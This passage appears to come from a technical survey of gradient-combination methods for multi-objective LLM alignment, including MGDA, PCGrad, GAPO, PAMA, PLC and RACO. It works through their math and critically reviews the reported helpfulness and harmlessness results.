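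The guarantees also assume exact gradients, but training estimates them from small batches of data. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) notes that exact gradients are often unavailable or take too much computation. The noise in these estimates averages out over many batches in a weighted sum with fixed weights, but not in MGDA, because there it also affects the weights.

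For example, if $g_1 = (4,0)$ is exact and half the batches estimate $g_2$ as $(2,1)$ and half as $(-4,1)$, the estimates average to the true value, $(-1,1)$. On the first kind of batch, the gradients seem not to conflict, and MGDA returns $(2,1)$, which worsens the true objective 2. On the second kind, it returns about $(0.06, 0.49)$. The average of the two updates is $(1.03, 0.75)$, whose inner product with the true $g_2$ is −0.28. Objective 2 therefore gets worse on average, even though every update was a common descent direction for its own batch.

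Yu and colleagues argue that PCGrad is unlikely to stall in practice, because two gradients estimated from a batch are noisy and will rarely point in exactly opposite directions.

### What Adam does to the combined vector

Developers usually pass the combined vector to an optimiser, most often Adam, rather than applying it directly. Adam keeps a running average of the vectors it receives and divides each coordinate by the typical size of its recent values. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) explain in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* that either operation can turn a common descent direction, which reduces every loss, into one that does not.

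The division changes the balance between coordinates. If past updates were ten times smaller in the first coordinate than in the second, Adam enlarges the first coordinate tenfold relative to the second. MGDA's vector $(\tfrac{2}{13}, \tfrac{10}{13})$ becomes $(\tfrac{20}{13}, \tfrac{10}{13})$, whose inner product with $g_2$ is −0.77, so the step worsens objective 2. On the first step, with no history, Adam reduces each coordinate to its sign. In the example, the average, MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad then all produce the same update, $(1,1)$, which leaves objective 2 unchanged. In a large model, the signs would differ between rules in some coordinates, but Adam would still remove much of the difference between the rules' updates.

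The running average delays the effect of each new vector, which contributes only 10% of the average at Adam's default setting. If recent updates averaged $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the rule now returns MGDA's vector, the new average is about $(1.37, 0.53)$, which still worsens objective 2.

Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *MAdam*, observed a reversal of this kind in a synthetic two-task problem, where Adam's rescaling raised a loss that the combined vector should have lowered. They also show that Adam blurs changes in the objectives' weights, because its estimates of typical gradient size still reflect the old weights after a switch. They therefore rescale the combined vector according to the current weights before passing it to Adam. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) considers a main and an auxiliary objective. It finds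 that a projection like PCGrad's protects the main objective under plain gradient descent but not under Adam, so it applies the projection after Adam's rescaling.

Hattler and colleagues use a simpler correction: they set to zero every coordinate of Adam's update whose sign disagrees with the combined vector, then enlarge the rest to compensate. This does not guarantee a common descent direction, but it brings the update closer to one. On three equations from physics, networks trained this way had errors 19% to 28% lower than networks trained with the same combination rule and unmodified Adam. The size of the gain may not carry over to language models, which are far larger and are trained on noisy human preferences rather than on equations to satisfy.

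## How are these rules used in reinforcement learning with reward models?

In reinforcement learning, each reward model can supply its own policy gradient, and a gradient-combination rule can merge these into one update. Gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), by Li and colleagues, does this with MGDA, which picks the shortest combination of the gradients. Several later methods work on the rewards' advantages instead, which takes less computation.

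### GAPO: rescaling the gradients before MGDA

GAPO tries to correct MGDA's bias towards short gradients. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy generates responses, and every reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm computes separate advantages for each objective $i$, builds a separate PPO loss from them and takes its gradient $g_i$.
3. It divides each gradient by the $p$-th power of its length:

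$$\tilde g_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}$$

4. It solves the MGDA problem for the rescaled gradients and steps against the result, $v = \sum_i \lambda_i \tilde g_i$.

MGDA gives every objective with a positive weight the same inner product with $v$. Here that applies to the rescaled gradients, so for the original ones

$$g_i^\top v = \|g_i\|^p\,\|v\|^2$$

With $p=0$ this is plain MGDA. With $p=1$ it scales each gradient to unit length, as described earlier, and each objective improves in proportion to the length of its original gradient. With $p=2$ each objective improves in proportion to the square of that length. Li and colleagues reason that an objective with a long gradient still has more to gain.

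When two gradients conflict, GAPO with $p=2$ moves in the same direction as PCGrad. Both methods improve each objective in proportion to the squared length of its gradient.

With two objectives and $p=1$, the MGDA step always sets both weights to one half, because the shortest combination of two vectors of length 1 is their midpoint.

### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, after supervised fine-tuning, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They scored helpfulness with a reward model and harmlessness with the negative of a cost model's output. The table gives average scores on 8,210 test prompts.

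| Training | Helpful | Harmless | Share of responses scored harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO on helpfulness | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO on harmlessness | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

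Training on one objective alone made the policy much worse on the other, and the policy trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO beat MGDA on both scores, but MGDA did about as well as a reward-side method that adapts the weights on the two rewards during training. On HH-RLHF prompts, which none of the policies had trained on, the reward-side method beat MGDA on both scores (12.37 and 8.54 against 10.90 and 8.22). GAPO with $p=1$ again beat both methods, scoring 12.56 and 9.82. The table doesn't include a fixed equal-weight sum of the rewards, which would have been the most informative baseline.

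Safe RLHF's low harmlessness score is partly due to its training constraint, which only required the average cost to be at most 0. The fine-tuned model already met this limit, with an average cost of −1.78. Li and colleagues suspect that the weight on harmlessness therefore fell quickly, leaving little pressure to improve harmlessness further.

These scores came from the same two reward models used in training, so a policy that had learned to exploit their mistakes would also score well. Li and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to compare each policy with the fine-tuned model, on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for harmlessness. GAPO with $p=1$ did better than Safe RLHF and was competitive with each single-objective policy on that policy's own objective. It also clearly beat $p=2$, although the two had similar reward-model scores on HH-RLHF. With 83 prompts, a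 win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences could be noise.

A published sample shows that helpfulness scores can track correctness only loosely. When the policies were asked for the area of a 20-sided die, only the $p=1$ policy worked from the area of a triangular face. But it gave the total for a one-inch side as 43.3 square inches, while its own formula gives 8.7.

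### How far GAPO's guarantee reaches

Li and colleagues prove that GAPO's update improves every objective, to first order, unless the model is already Pareto stationary. In one version of the abstract, they also claim that GAPO converges towards a Pareto-optimal solution, which their theorems do not establish. The version in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, omits this claim.

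The proof also assumes gradients for the whole network, but the implementation uses only last-layer gradients to save memory. The guarantee therefore covers only the last layer's parameters, with the rest of the network held fixed. Suppose the full gradients have the same lengths and angle between them as $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, but their last-layer parts are equally long. GAPO with $p=1$ would then divide both by the same number, and the full update would point along the plain average of the full gradients, which worsens objective 2. Quinton and Rey's way of computing inner products without storing full gradients would avoid the memory problem.

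It is also unclear which update the experiments used. The paper's main text combines the rescaled gradients, but a formula in its appendix applies the weights $\lambda_i$ to the original PPO losses. For two objectives and $p=1$, both weights are one half, so the appendix formula is ordinary training on an equal-weight sum of the two losses. If the code follows that formula, GAPO's lead over MGDA comes from dropping MGDA's adaptive weights.

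### P-GAPO: adding the user's weights

GAPO produces a single compromise. To let users choose, Li and colleagues propose P-GAPO, which drops the MGDA problem and applies the user's weights to unit-length gradients:

$$d = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

This is a weighted sum with a different unit of measurement, and it doesn't guarantee a common improvement. With two objectives and an angle $\phi$ between the gradients, the update worsens objective 2 whenever

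$$w_2 + w_1\cos\phi < 0$$

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this happens at any cosine below −0.25. With 0.6 and 0.4, the threshold is −0.67. The gradients in the running example have a cosine of −0.71, so they fall below it. A user who puts 80% of the weight on one objective may well accept a loss on the other, but then the method offers no more protection than a weighted sum.

Li and colleagues trained P-GAPO and a weighted sum of rewards at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO was mostly better at 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8, which they attribute to its more direct pursuit of the main objective. Both fronts lay entirely above the one from rewarded soups, the parameter-averaging method. The weighted sum applies the weights to rewards, while P-GAPO applies them to unit-length gradients, so comparing the fronts is fairer than comparing individual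 points at the same weight. All of these results come from one base model.

### ORPG: rescaling when the gradients agree

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a separate clipped policy objective for each reward, but computes the gradients over all trainable parameters. When two gradients conflict, ORPG uses PCGrad's projection. If one objective has priority, ORPG projects only the other objective's gradient.

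ORPG differs from PCGrad when the gradients agree. PCGrad adds agreeing gradients, so a long gradient dominates the sum. ORPG also computes a second sum, in which each gradient's length is raised to a power $q$ between 0 and 1. It then turns the original sum towards the second, more strongly the more closely the gradients agree, and keeps the original sum's length. For gradients $(4,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with $q=\tfrac12$ and the strongest mixing, the resulting update improves the second objective by about 4% more than the plain sum would, and the first by about 1.5% less.

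Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct three times with each method and averaged the scores over three sets of prompts. ORPG scored 5.59 on usefulness and 6.90 on harmlessness. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, scored 5.17 and 6.44, and GRPO scored 5.11 and 6.41. In their component tests, more of the gain came from the rule for agreeing gradients than from the projection. Like the GAPO results, this suggests that balancing the gradients' lengths matters more than removing conflict between their directions.

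A second experiment, on mathematics with a reward for short answers, is harder to interpret. ORPG averaged 66.7% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for GRPO and 59.3% for GDPO, but its answers were longer, averaging 2,554 tokens compared with 1,568 for GRPO and 1,392 for GDPO. ORPG also compared lengths only among correct answers. The GDPO experiments showed that restricting a length reward to correct answers raises accuracy by itself, so the combination rule may not explain all of ORPG's higher accuracy.

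### PAMA: replacing gradients with advantages

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents PAMA, a method that avoids a separate backward pass for each objective. It starts from a variant of PPO that replaces negative advantages with zero, so training reinforces only tokens that did better than expected and doesn't directly suppress the others.

For a single token, every objective's gradient is then a multiple of the same vector, the gradient of the token's probability $\pi$. Leaving aside PPO's clipping, the multiplier is the advantage $A_i$ divided by the token's reference probability. The length of any combination therefore satisfies

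$$\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2 \le \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i A_i\Big)^2 \Big\|\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big\|^2$$

PAMA minimises the first factor on the right, which contains only one number per objective. The weighted average of some non-negative numbers is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest of them, so the solution is

$$A_{\mathrm{PAMA}} = \min_i\, \max(A_i, 0)$$

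A token with advantages of 2 and 0.5 counts as 0.5. If any objective's advantage is zero or negative, the token has no effect on the policy.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, assuming the loss gradients change smoothly, the learning rate is small enough and the rewards are bounded. Their proof treats the policy as a single number, as though the model assigned a probability to only one token. With more tokens, PAMA can stop too early. Suppose a batch contains two tokens whose probabilities depend on separate parameters. Objective 1 gives them advantages of 2 and −1, and objective 2 gives them −1 and 2. Making both tokens more likely by the same small amount improves both objectives, since each gains more from one token than it loses from the other. MGDA would find that update, but PAMA sets both tokens' advantages to zero, so it leaves the policy unchanged.

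The saving claimed for PAMA covers only the work of choosing the objectives' weights. He and Maghsudi compare $O(n)$ operations for PAMA with $O(n^2 d)$ for MGDA, where $n$ is the number of objectives and $d$ the number of parameters. With ten objectives and ten billion parameters, that is 10 operations against a trillion. But every method must still run the model and compute at least one gradient over its trainable parameters, so the practical saving is closer to a factor of $n$ in backward passes, which is still useful. He and Maghsudi trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB graphics card, using 8-bit model weights and a small set of trainable parameters.

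The experiments compare PAMA with a weighted sum of rewards and with a version of MGDA that also works on advantages but, unlike PAMA, keeps the negative ones. They therefore don't test MGDA on actual gradients. The table shows average rewards on test prompts, with longer responses counting as better.

| Model | Reward | Advantage-based MGDA | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125M | positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
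| GPT-2, 125M | length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2, 7B | length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

PAMA scored highest on both rewards with GPT-2, where He and Maghsudi used eight random seeds. With LLaMA-2, where they used one seed, it scored highest on harmlessness but lowest on length. They describe the LLaMA-2 result as a favourable trade-off, but none of the three methods matches or beats another on both rewards with that model.

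In an independent test, the interference study by Lu and Jiang, PAMA failed to learn on either of two small Qwen models. MGDA lost accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B but improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity together on Qwen3-1.7B. PAMA's strict minimum may explain its failure. If the three advantages were independent and each was positive half the time, only one token in eight would have any effect.

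### Pareto-Lenient Consensus: accepting temporary losses

MGDA, PCGrad and PAMA all stop when they find no update that improves every objective. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that stopping there can be premature, because reaching a model that is better on every objective may require making one objective worse first.

A model with one parameter $\theta$ shows how. Let the average rewards be

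$$J_1 = \theta, \qquad J_2 = \theta^2 - 2\theta$$

At $\theta=0$ both rewards are zero. A small increase in $\theta$ raises $J_1$ and lowers $J_2$, and a small decrease does the opposite, so the point is Pareto stationary. Both rewards reach 3 at $\theta=3$, but $J_2$ first falls to −1 at $\theta=1$, so a rule that requires every step to improve both rewards stays at $\theta=0$. A fixed weighted sum moves $\theta$ toward 3, provided that objective 1 has more than two thirds of the weight.

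Tan and colleagues' method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), discounts one objective's loss when the others gain. For objective $k$ on a given token, it first measures the others' gain, called the coalition surplus:

$$S_{-k} = \sum_{j\ne k}\frac{w_j}{\|w_{-k}\|}A_j$$

Here $w_{-k}$ is the list of the other objectives' weights. If objective $k$ has a negative advantage and the surplus is not negative, PLC multiplies that advantage by

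$$m_k = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{S_{-k}}{\tau}\right)$$

Otherwise $m_k = 1$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the discount grows with the surplus. PPO then trains on the single advantage $\sum_k w_k m_k A_k$, so PLC never computes separate gradients, although its paper describes it as gradient rectification. With two objectives, the "coalition" is the other objective, and $S_{-k}$ is that objective's advantage.

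The table compares the advantage that each method gives to a single token, with equal weights and $\tau=0.5$.

| Advantages on the two objectives | Weighted sum | PAMA | PLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 and −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| −1 and −2 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The third row shows that PLC can reinforce a token that lowers objective 2 by three times as much as it raises objective 1, because the discount depends on the size of the gain and not the loss. PLC also uses only current advantages, so it treats a dip that leads to a better model the same as a permanent loss.

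Tan and colleagues prove that PLC can leave points where the weighted gradients cancel, and that it eventually converges. The first result assumes that the weighted sum of the rewards curves upwards in the direction the gaining objectives favour, which comes close to assuming that a way out exists. The second assumes that advantages shrink towards zero late in training, so that the discount fades. This need not happen while the model still produces better and worse responses to the same prompt, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that leniency could stay active for a long time.

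A comparison of PLC and GAPO used Llama-3.1-8B, trained on HH-RLHF prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as an outside judge that scored responses from 0 to 10. PLC averaged 7.49 over the two objectives and GAPO averaged 7.03. However, a policy trained on a single objective averaged 7.13, slightly more than GAPO, and PLC on a 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.56, slightly more than on the 8-billion-parameter one. The judge's scores may therefore be a poor measure of how well a method handles conflict. The training settings also differed, as the GAPO baseline used a quarter of PLC's learning rate but trained for two epochs instead of one.

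The rewards vary irregularly with temperature. On humour and helpfulness, the two rewards added up to 2.68 at $\tau=0.01$, 2.72 at 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. Tan and colleagues conclude that low temperatures work best, but the total is lowest at 0.5, the value in their configuration, and rises again at 1. Variation between training runs could explain much of this pattern.

### Learning from shoppers' likes, dislikes and clicks

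*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (September 2026) presents MMPO, a system that applies gradient separation to feedback from real users. Mao, Zhang and colleagues worked with the Chinese retailer JD.com on a model that picks out technical terms in product descriptions and explains them. Shoppers can click a highlighted term and like or dislike its explanation. MMPO trains on rewards for completeness, accuracy, coverage, new terms and user interest. The user-interest reward is based on three months of clicks, likes and dislikes.

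Raw feedback is a poor reward because popular categories such as smartphones get plenty of it, while niche ones get almost none. Mao and colleagues adjust the feedback for how often shoppers saw each item, then smooth the reward model's scores so that terms similar to a popular one also earn some reward.

During the gradient update, MMPO ranks the objectives by priority. It turns the first gradient into a direction of length 1, removes from the second gradient any component along that direction, and continues in this way until it has a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $U$. It then expresses the summed gradient in these coordinates and rebuilds it:

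$$c = U^\top g_{\mathrm{sum}}, \qquad g_{\mathrm{update}} = Uc$$

This step by itself doesn't change the summed gradient, although Mao and colleagues say that it filters out conflicts. The sum already lies in the space that the directions span, so $Uc$ equals $g_{\mathrm{sum}}$. For the gradients $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, the directions are the two axes and the sum stays $(3,1)$, which still worsens objective 2.

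The next step changes the update by limiting each coordinate. MMPO computes extra gradients from prompts that explicitly ask for complete, accurate or well-covered output, and uses their smallest and largest values on each coordinate as the limits. If the limits on the first coordinate were 0 and 0.5, the update would become $(0.5,1)$, which improves both objectives. If the upper limit were 2, the update would be $(2,1)$, which doesn't improve both. The limits therefore reduce one objective's dominance but don't guarantee that every objective improves.

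An ablation on 1,000 products fits this reading. All the versions below train Qwen3-8B with smoothed rewards.

| Training | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.6% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with separated gradients | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| GRPO with coordinate limits | 90.2% | 72.8% |
| Both (MMPO) | 93.4% | 74.6% |

Separation alone slightly raised one of the two measures and slightly lowered the other, and the limits produced nearly all of the gain. Reward smoothing mattered even more, since GRPO's completeness and accuracy were both below 5% without it.

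Mao and colleagues then ran a two-week test on 10% of the site's traffic. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, the MMPO-trained model raised the value of sales that began with a click on the feature by 5.1% (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 6.9%) and orders by 3.1%. The test supports the system as a whole, but DeepSeek-V3 had a different architecture and no MMPO training, so the test doesn't show how much the gradient step contributed. The published results also omit like and dislike rates, two of the signals that the system was trained to improve. On a public tool-calling benchmark, with Qwen3-8B as the base model for all three methods, MMPO averaged 69.4% accuracy, GDPO 68.9% and GRPO 68.6%.

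## How are these rules used directly on preference pairs?

DPO suits gradient-combination rules because each objective's labels already define a separate loss. Let $z_i$ be the gap in implicit reward between the response that objective $i$ prefers, $y_i^+$, and the other response, $y_i^-$. The objective's loss and gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(z_i)\big], \qquad g_i = -\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-z_i)\,\nabla z_i\big]$$

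Training computes one gradient per objective on each batch, combines them and updates the model with the result, without reward models or generated text. On a single conflicting pair, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no rule can improve both objectives on that pair. A rule can help only by balancing the objectives better across a batch of different pairs.

### MGDA-Decoupled: dividing gradients by losses

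MGDA gives most weight to the shortest gradient, which is a poor choice when that gradient is short because its objective is nearly satisfied. Vári-Kakas and colleagues, whose two-loss toy problem showed MGDA stalling for this reason, propose MGDA-Decoupled. It finds MGDA's coefficients for gradients divided by their losses, then applies those coefficients to the original gradients:

$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i\ge 0,\;\sum_i c_i = 1, \qquad\text{then}\qquad d = \sum_{i=1}^n c_i\, g_i$$

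With two conflicting gradients, the objective with the smaller ratio $\|g_i\|/\mathcal{L}_i$ gets the larger coefficient. The inverse ratio, $\mathcal{L}_i/\|g_i\|$, is a rough estimate of how far the parameters are from that objective's minimum, assuming the minimum loss is zero. In the toy problem, the starting point is 1.44 from the first loss's minimum and 0.18 from the second's. The estimates are 0.72 and 0.09, about half the true distances, so they correctly show that the first objective is much further from its minimum.

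MGDA-Decoupled reached the shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA with unit-length gradients and 1,201 for the equal-weight sum. GroupDRO, which raises the weight of objectives with high losses, took 823 steps. MGDA-Decoupled avoids plain MGDA's stall because of how the second loss behaves near the circle where it is zero. The loss shrinks with the square of the distance to the circle, while its gradient shrinks only in proportion to that distance. The ratio of its gradient to the loss therefore grows, which reduces the weight of the satisfied objective.

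The correction is milder for DPO losses. On one pair, the ratio of gradient length to loss is $\sigma(-z)/(-\log\sigma(z))$ times the length of $\nabla z$. The first factor is 0.72 at $z=0$ and 0.94 at $z=2$, and it never exceeds 1. Suppose objective 1 is at $z=0$, objective 2 is at $z=2$, and their $\nabla z$ vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Plain MGDA puts only 5% of the weight on objective 1, although its loss is higher. MGDA-Decoupled puts 63% on it, which removes the bias but is not far from equal weights.

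Applying the coefficients to the raw gradients also loses MGDA's guarantee of a common descent direction. Take the gradients $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$ again, and let the first loss be twice the second. The coefficients are 0.4 and 0.6, and the update is

$$d = 0.4\,(4,0) + 0.6\,(-1,1) = (1,\,0.6)$$

Its inner product with $g_2$ is −0.4, so the step worsens objective 2. Applying the same coefficients to the divided gradients would have given a vector in the direction $(0.2, 0.6)$, which improves both objectives. At the first step of DPO training, every loss equals $\log 2$, so MGDA-Decoupled starts out identical to plain MGDA.

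### Results on UltraFeedback

Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback. For each objective, they formed all six pairs from a prompt's four responses and kept the pairs whose two responses had different scores. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the highest-scoring response in the dataset. The table shows net win rates (wins minus losses, in percentage points) for Gemma-2-2b.

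| Training | Overall | Instruction-following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.8 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| equal-weight sum | 14.8 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 11.4 |
| MGDA, unit-length gradients | 14.4 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

MGDA-Decoupled gained 2.3 points overall before rounding, the only statistically significant overall gain over the starting model. It beat equal weights by only 1.2 points overall and by 0.3 to 0.7 on each objective. The significance tests compare each method with the starting model, not with equal weights. They also resample test prompts, so they do not account for variation between training runs.

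On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, every method gained significantly. MGDA-Decoupled gained 4.7 points overall, while equal weights and unit-length MGDA each gained about 4. MGDA-Decoupled also beat equal weights on all four objectives on both models, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues interpret as a sign that it gets closer to the Pareto front. The consistency is encouraging, but the objectives are highly correlated, so the eight results are far from independent.

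Vári-Kakas and colleagues use harmlessness as their example of an objective that opposes the rest, but it was not among the four objectives in their experiment. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about strong conflicts. They acknowledge that the objectives share prompts and responses, which reduces conflict. They add that the high $\beta$ of 0.5 they needed for stable training holds the model close to the reference, which may also make the gradients more alike.

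### AMoPO: weights from the model's confidence

Adaptive weights need not come from gradients. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, keep a weighted sum of losses but draw the weights at random, based on how confidently the model predicts the training responses. For each objective $k$, they add a template to the prompt that names the objective and gives a score for it. Under the resulting prompt $x_k$, a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens has the implicit reward

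$$r_k(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_k)$$

With weights $\alpha_k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \alpha_k \log\sigma\big(r_k(y_w) - r_k(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, as in SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

The preferred response $y_w$ is the same for every objective, so no pair can conflict in this loss. The objectives differ only through the prompts.

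To set the weights, AMoPO computes the mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ of the token probabilities under each prompt. It then draws a number from each normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$ and uses a softmax to turn the draws into positive weights that sum to 1. Objectives with higher mean probabilities therefore tend to get slightly more weight. The effect is small because the means lie between 0 and 1, so in practice the method is close to equal weighting with noise. For example, means of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 correspond to weights of about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The random draws can matter more, since draws of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 give weights of about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24.

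Liu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 for helpfulness, correctness and instruction-following and compared the sampled weights with fixed equal ones. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates against GPT-4 models, and MT-Bench scores are ratings out of 10.

| Qwen2.5 model | Weights | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | equal | 57.6% | 65.2% | 8.44 |
| 7B | sampled | 58.5% | 64.4% | 8.63 |
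| 14B | equal | 63.6% | 72.8% | 8.97 |
| 14B | sampled | 63.9% | 73.4% | 9.0 |
| 32B | equal | 65.3% | 88.4% | 9.1 |
| 32B | sampled | 69.3% | 92.0% | 9.3 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the larger gains at 32B to bigger models being better at finding a suitable balance. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so each of those two gains is a little under two standard errors if the two models' results are treated as independent.

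Most of AMoPO's advantage over other methods does not depend on the sampled weights. At 14B, AMoPO with equal weights already beat the best competing method's scores of 59.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 71.2% on Arena-Hard. The abstract reports a 28.5% improvement over baselines, much larger than these leads of two to five points over the strongest competitors. The benchmarks measure overall answer quality, and correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same objective in HelpSteer2, so the results are weak evidence about how well AMoPO handles conflicting objectives.

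### RACO: correcting the weighted gradient

Neither MGDA-Decoupled nor AMoPO takes its weights from the user. RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives), which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from the user's weights $w$ and adds a clipped version of CAGrad's correction. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
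2. Find CAGrad's coefficients $p$, using this $g_0$ in place of the average gradient.
3. Clip each coefficient to the user's weight, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$, and form the mixture $\tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$.
4. Scale the mixture to length 1 and add it to the weighted gradient:

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}$$

With two objectives, the second step has a closed-form solution, so it adds little computation beyond the separate gradients. The clipping is meant to stop an objective with a small weight from dominating the correction. In a toy example, Chen and colleagues give the two objectives weights of 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad's coefficients are 0.69 and 0.31. Clipping lowers the first to 0.05 and leaves the second unchanged, so the first objective's share of the correction falls from 69% to 14%.

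The share is still above 5% because the fourth step rescales the mixture. An objective's share of the correction can therefore exceed its weight even after clipping, and clipping changes nothing when only one coefficient is non-zero. If $p=(0,1)$, the clipped mixture is $w_2 g_2$, and scaling it to length 1 gives $g_2/\|g_2\|$ whatever the value of $w_2$. This happens with the gradients $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and $c=0.5$, where the whole correction points along $g_2$ with or without clipping.

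When clipping changes the update, the worst objective improves less than it would with CAGrad's unclipped vector. The unclipped vector maximizes the worst objective's improvement within a ball around $g_0$, and the clipped vector lies in the same ball.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Let $\mathcal{L}_w = \sum_i w_i\mathcal{L}_i$ be the weighted loss. Chen and colleagues prove that if the losses have smoothly changing gradients, the step size $\eta$ is small enough and $c$ is below 1, then the shortest weighted gradient in the first $T$ steps satisfies

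$$\min_{t<T}\big\|g_0^{(t)}\big\|^2 \le \frac{2}{1-c^2}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}_w^{\mathrm{start}}}{\eta T}$$

$\mathcal{L}_w^{\mathrm{start}}$ is the weighted loss before training. Any point that training converges to is stationary for the weighted loss, and therefore Pareto stationary.

Plain gradient descent on the weighted loss has the same guarantee, since it is the case $c=0$. The bound is tightest there and 2.8 times as large at $c=0.8$. As with unclipped CAGrad, any advantage over a weighted sum must therefore come from the path taken during training or from ending at a better stationary point, which the theorem does not address. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish global Pareto optimality or cover gradients estimated from small batches.

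A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, clipping gives a stronger guarantee than unclipped CAGrad on how much one step lowers $\mathcal{L}_w$. The theorem does not compare clipping with plain descent. The toy example includes all three methods. It has two prompts, and the objectives conflict on both. The two losses start at 1.41 and 0.41, and the weighted loss starts at 0.46.

| Method | $\mathcal{L}_1, \mathcal{L}_2$ after 1 step | $\mathcal{L}_w$ after 1 step | $\mathcal{L}_1, \mathcal{L}_2$ after 100 steps | $\mathcal{L}_w$ after 100 steps |
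|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | 1.47, 0.37 | 0.42 | 2.87, 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.39, 0.39 | 0.44 | 1.77, 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Clipped CAGrad | 1.51, 0.33 | 0.39 | 2.19, 0.12 | 0.22 |

Unclipped CAGrad improved both objectives on the first step, but with clipping, the step worsened objective 1. Clipped CAGrad had the lowest weighted loss at that point, but its correction was almost parallel to the weighted gradient (cosine 0.98), so it mainly made the step longer. Plain gradient descent with a larger learning rate would have had a similar effect.

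The weighted loss on a conflicting pair is smallest when $\sigma(z)=w$, so the minimum here is $-0.05\log 0.05 - 0.95\log 0.95 \approx 0.20$. After 100 steps, plain descent had reached this minimum to two decimal places, while the two versions of CAGrad were still approaching it.

### What the summary margins measure

Chen and colleagues' main summarisation experiment trained Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B on Reddit TL;DR for quality and conciseness. They compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, at five weightings from 0.2 to 0.8. On 2,000 held-out pairs, they measured a margin for each objective:

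$$m_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x)\big)\big]$$

RACO had the outermost Pareto front on both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama's quality margin, but only RACO also improved the conciseness margin. Chen and colleagues conclude that RACO finds updates that benefit both objectives.

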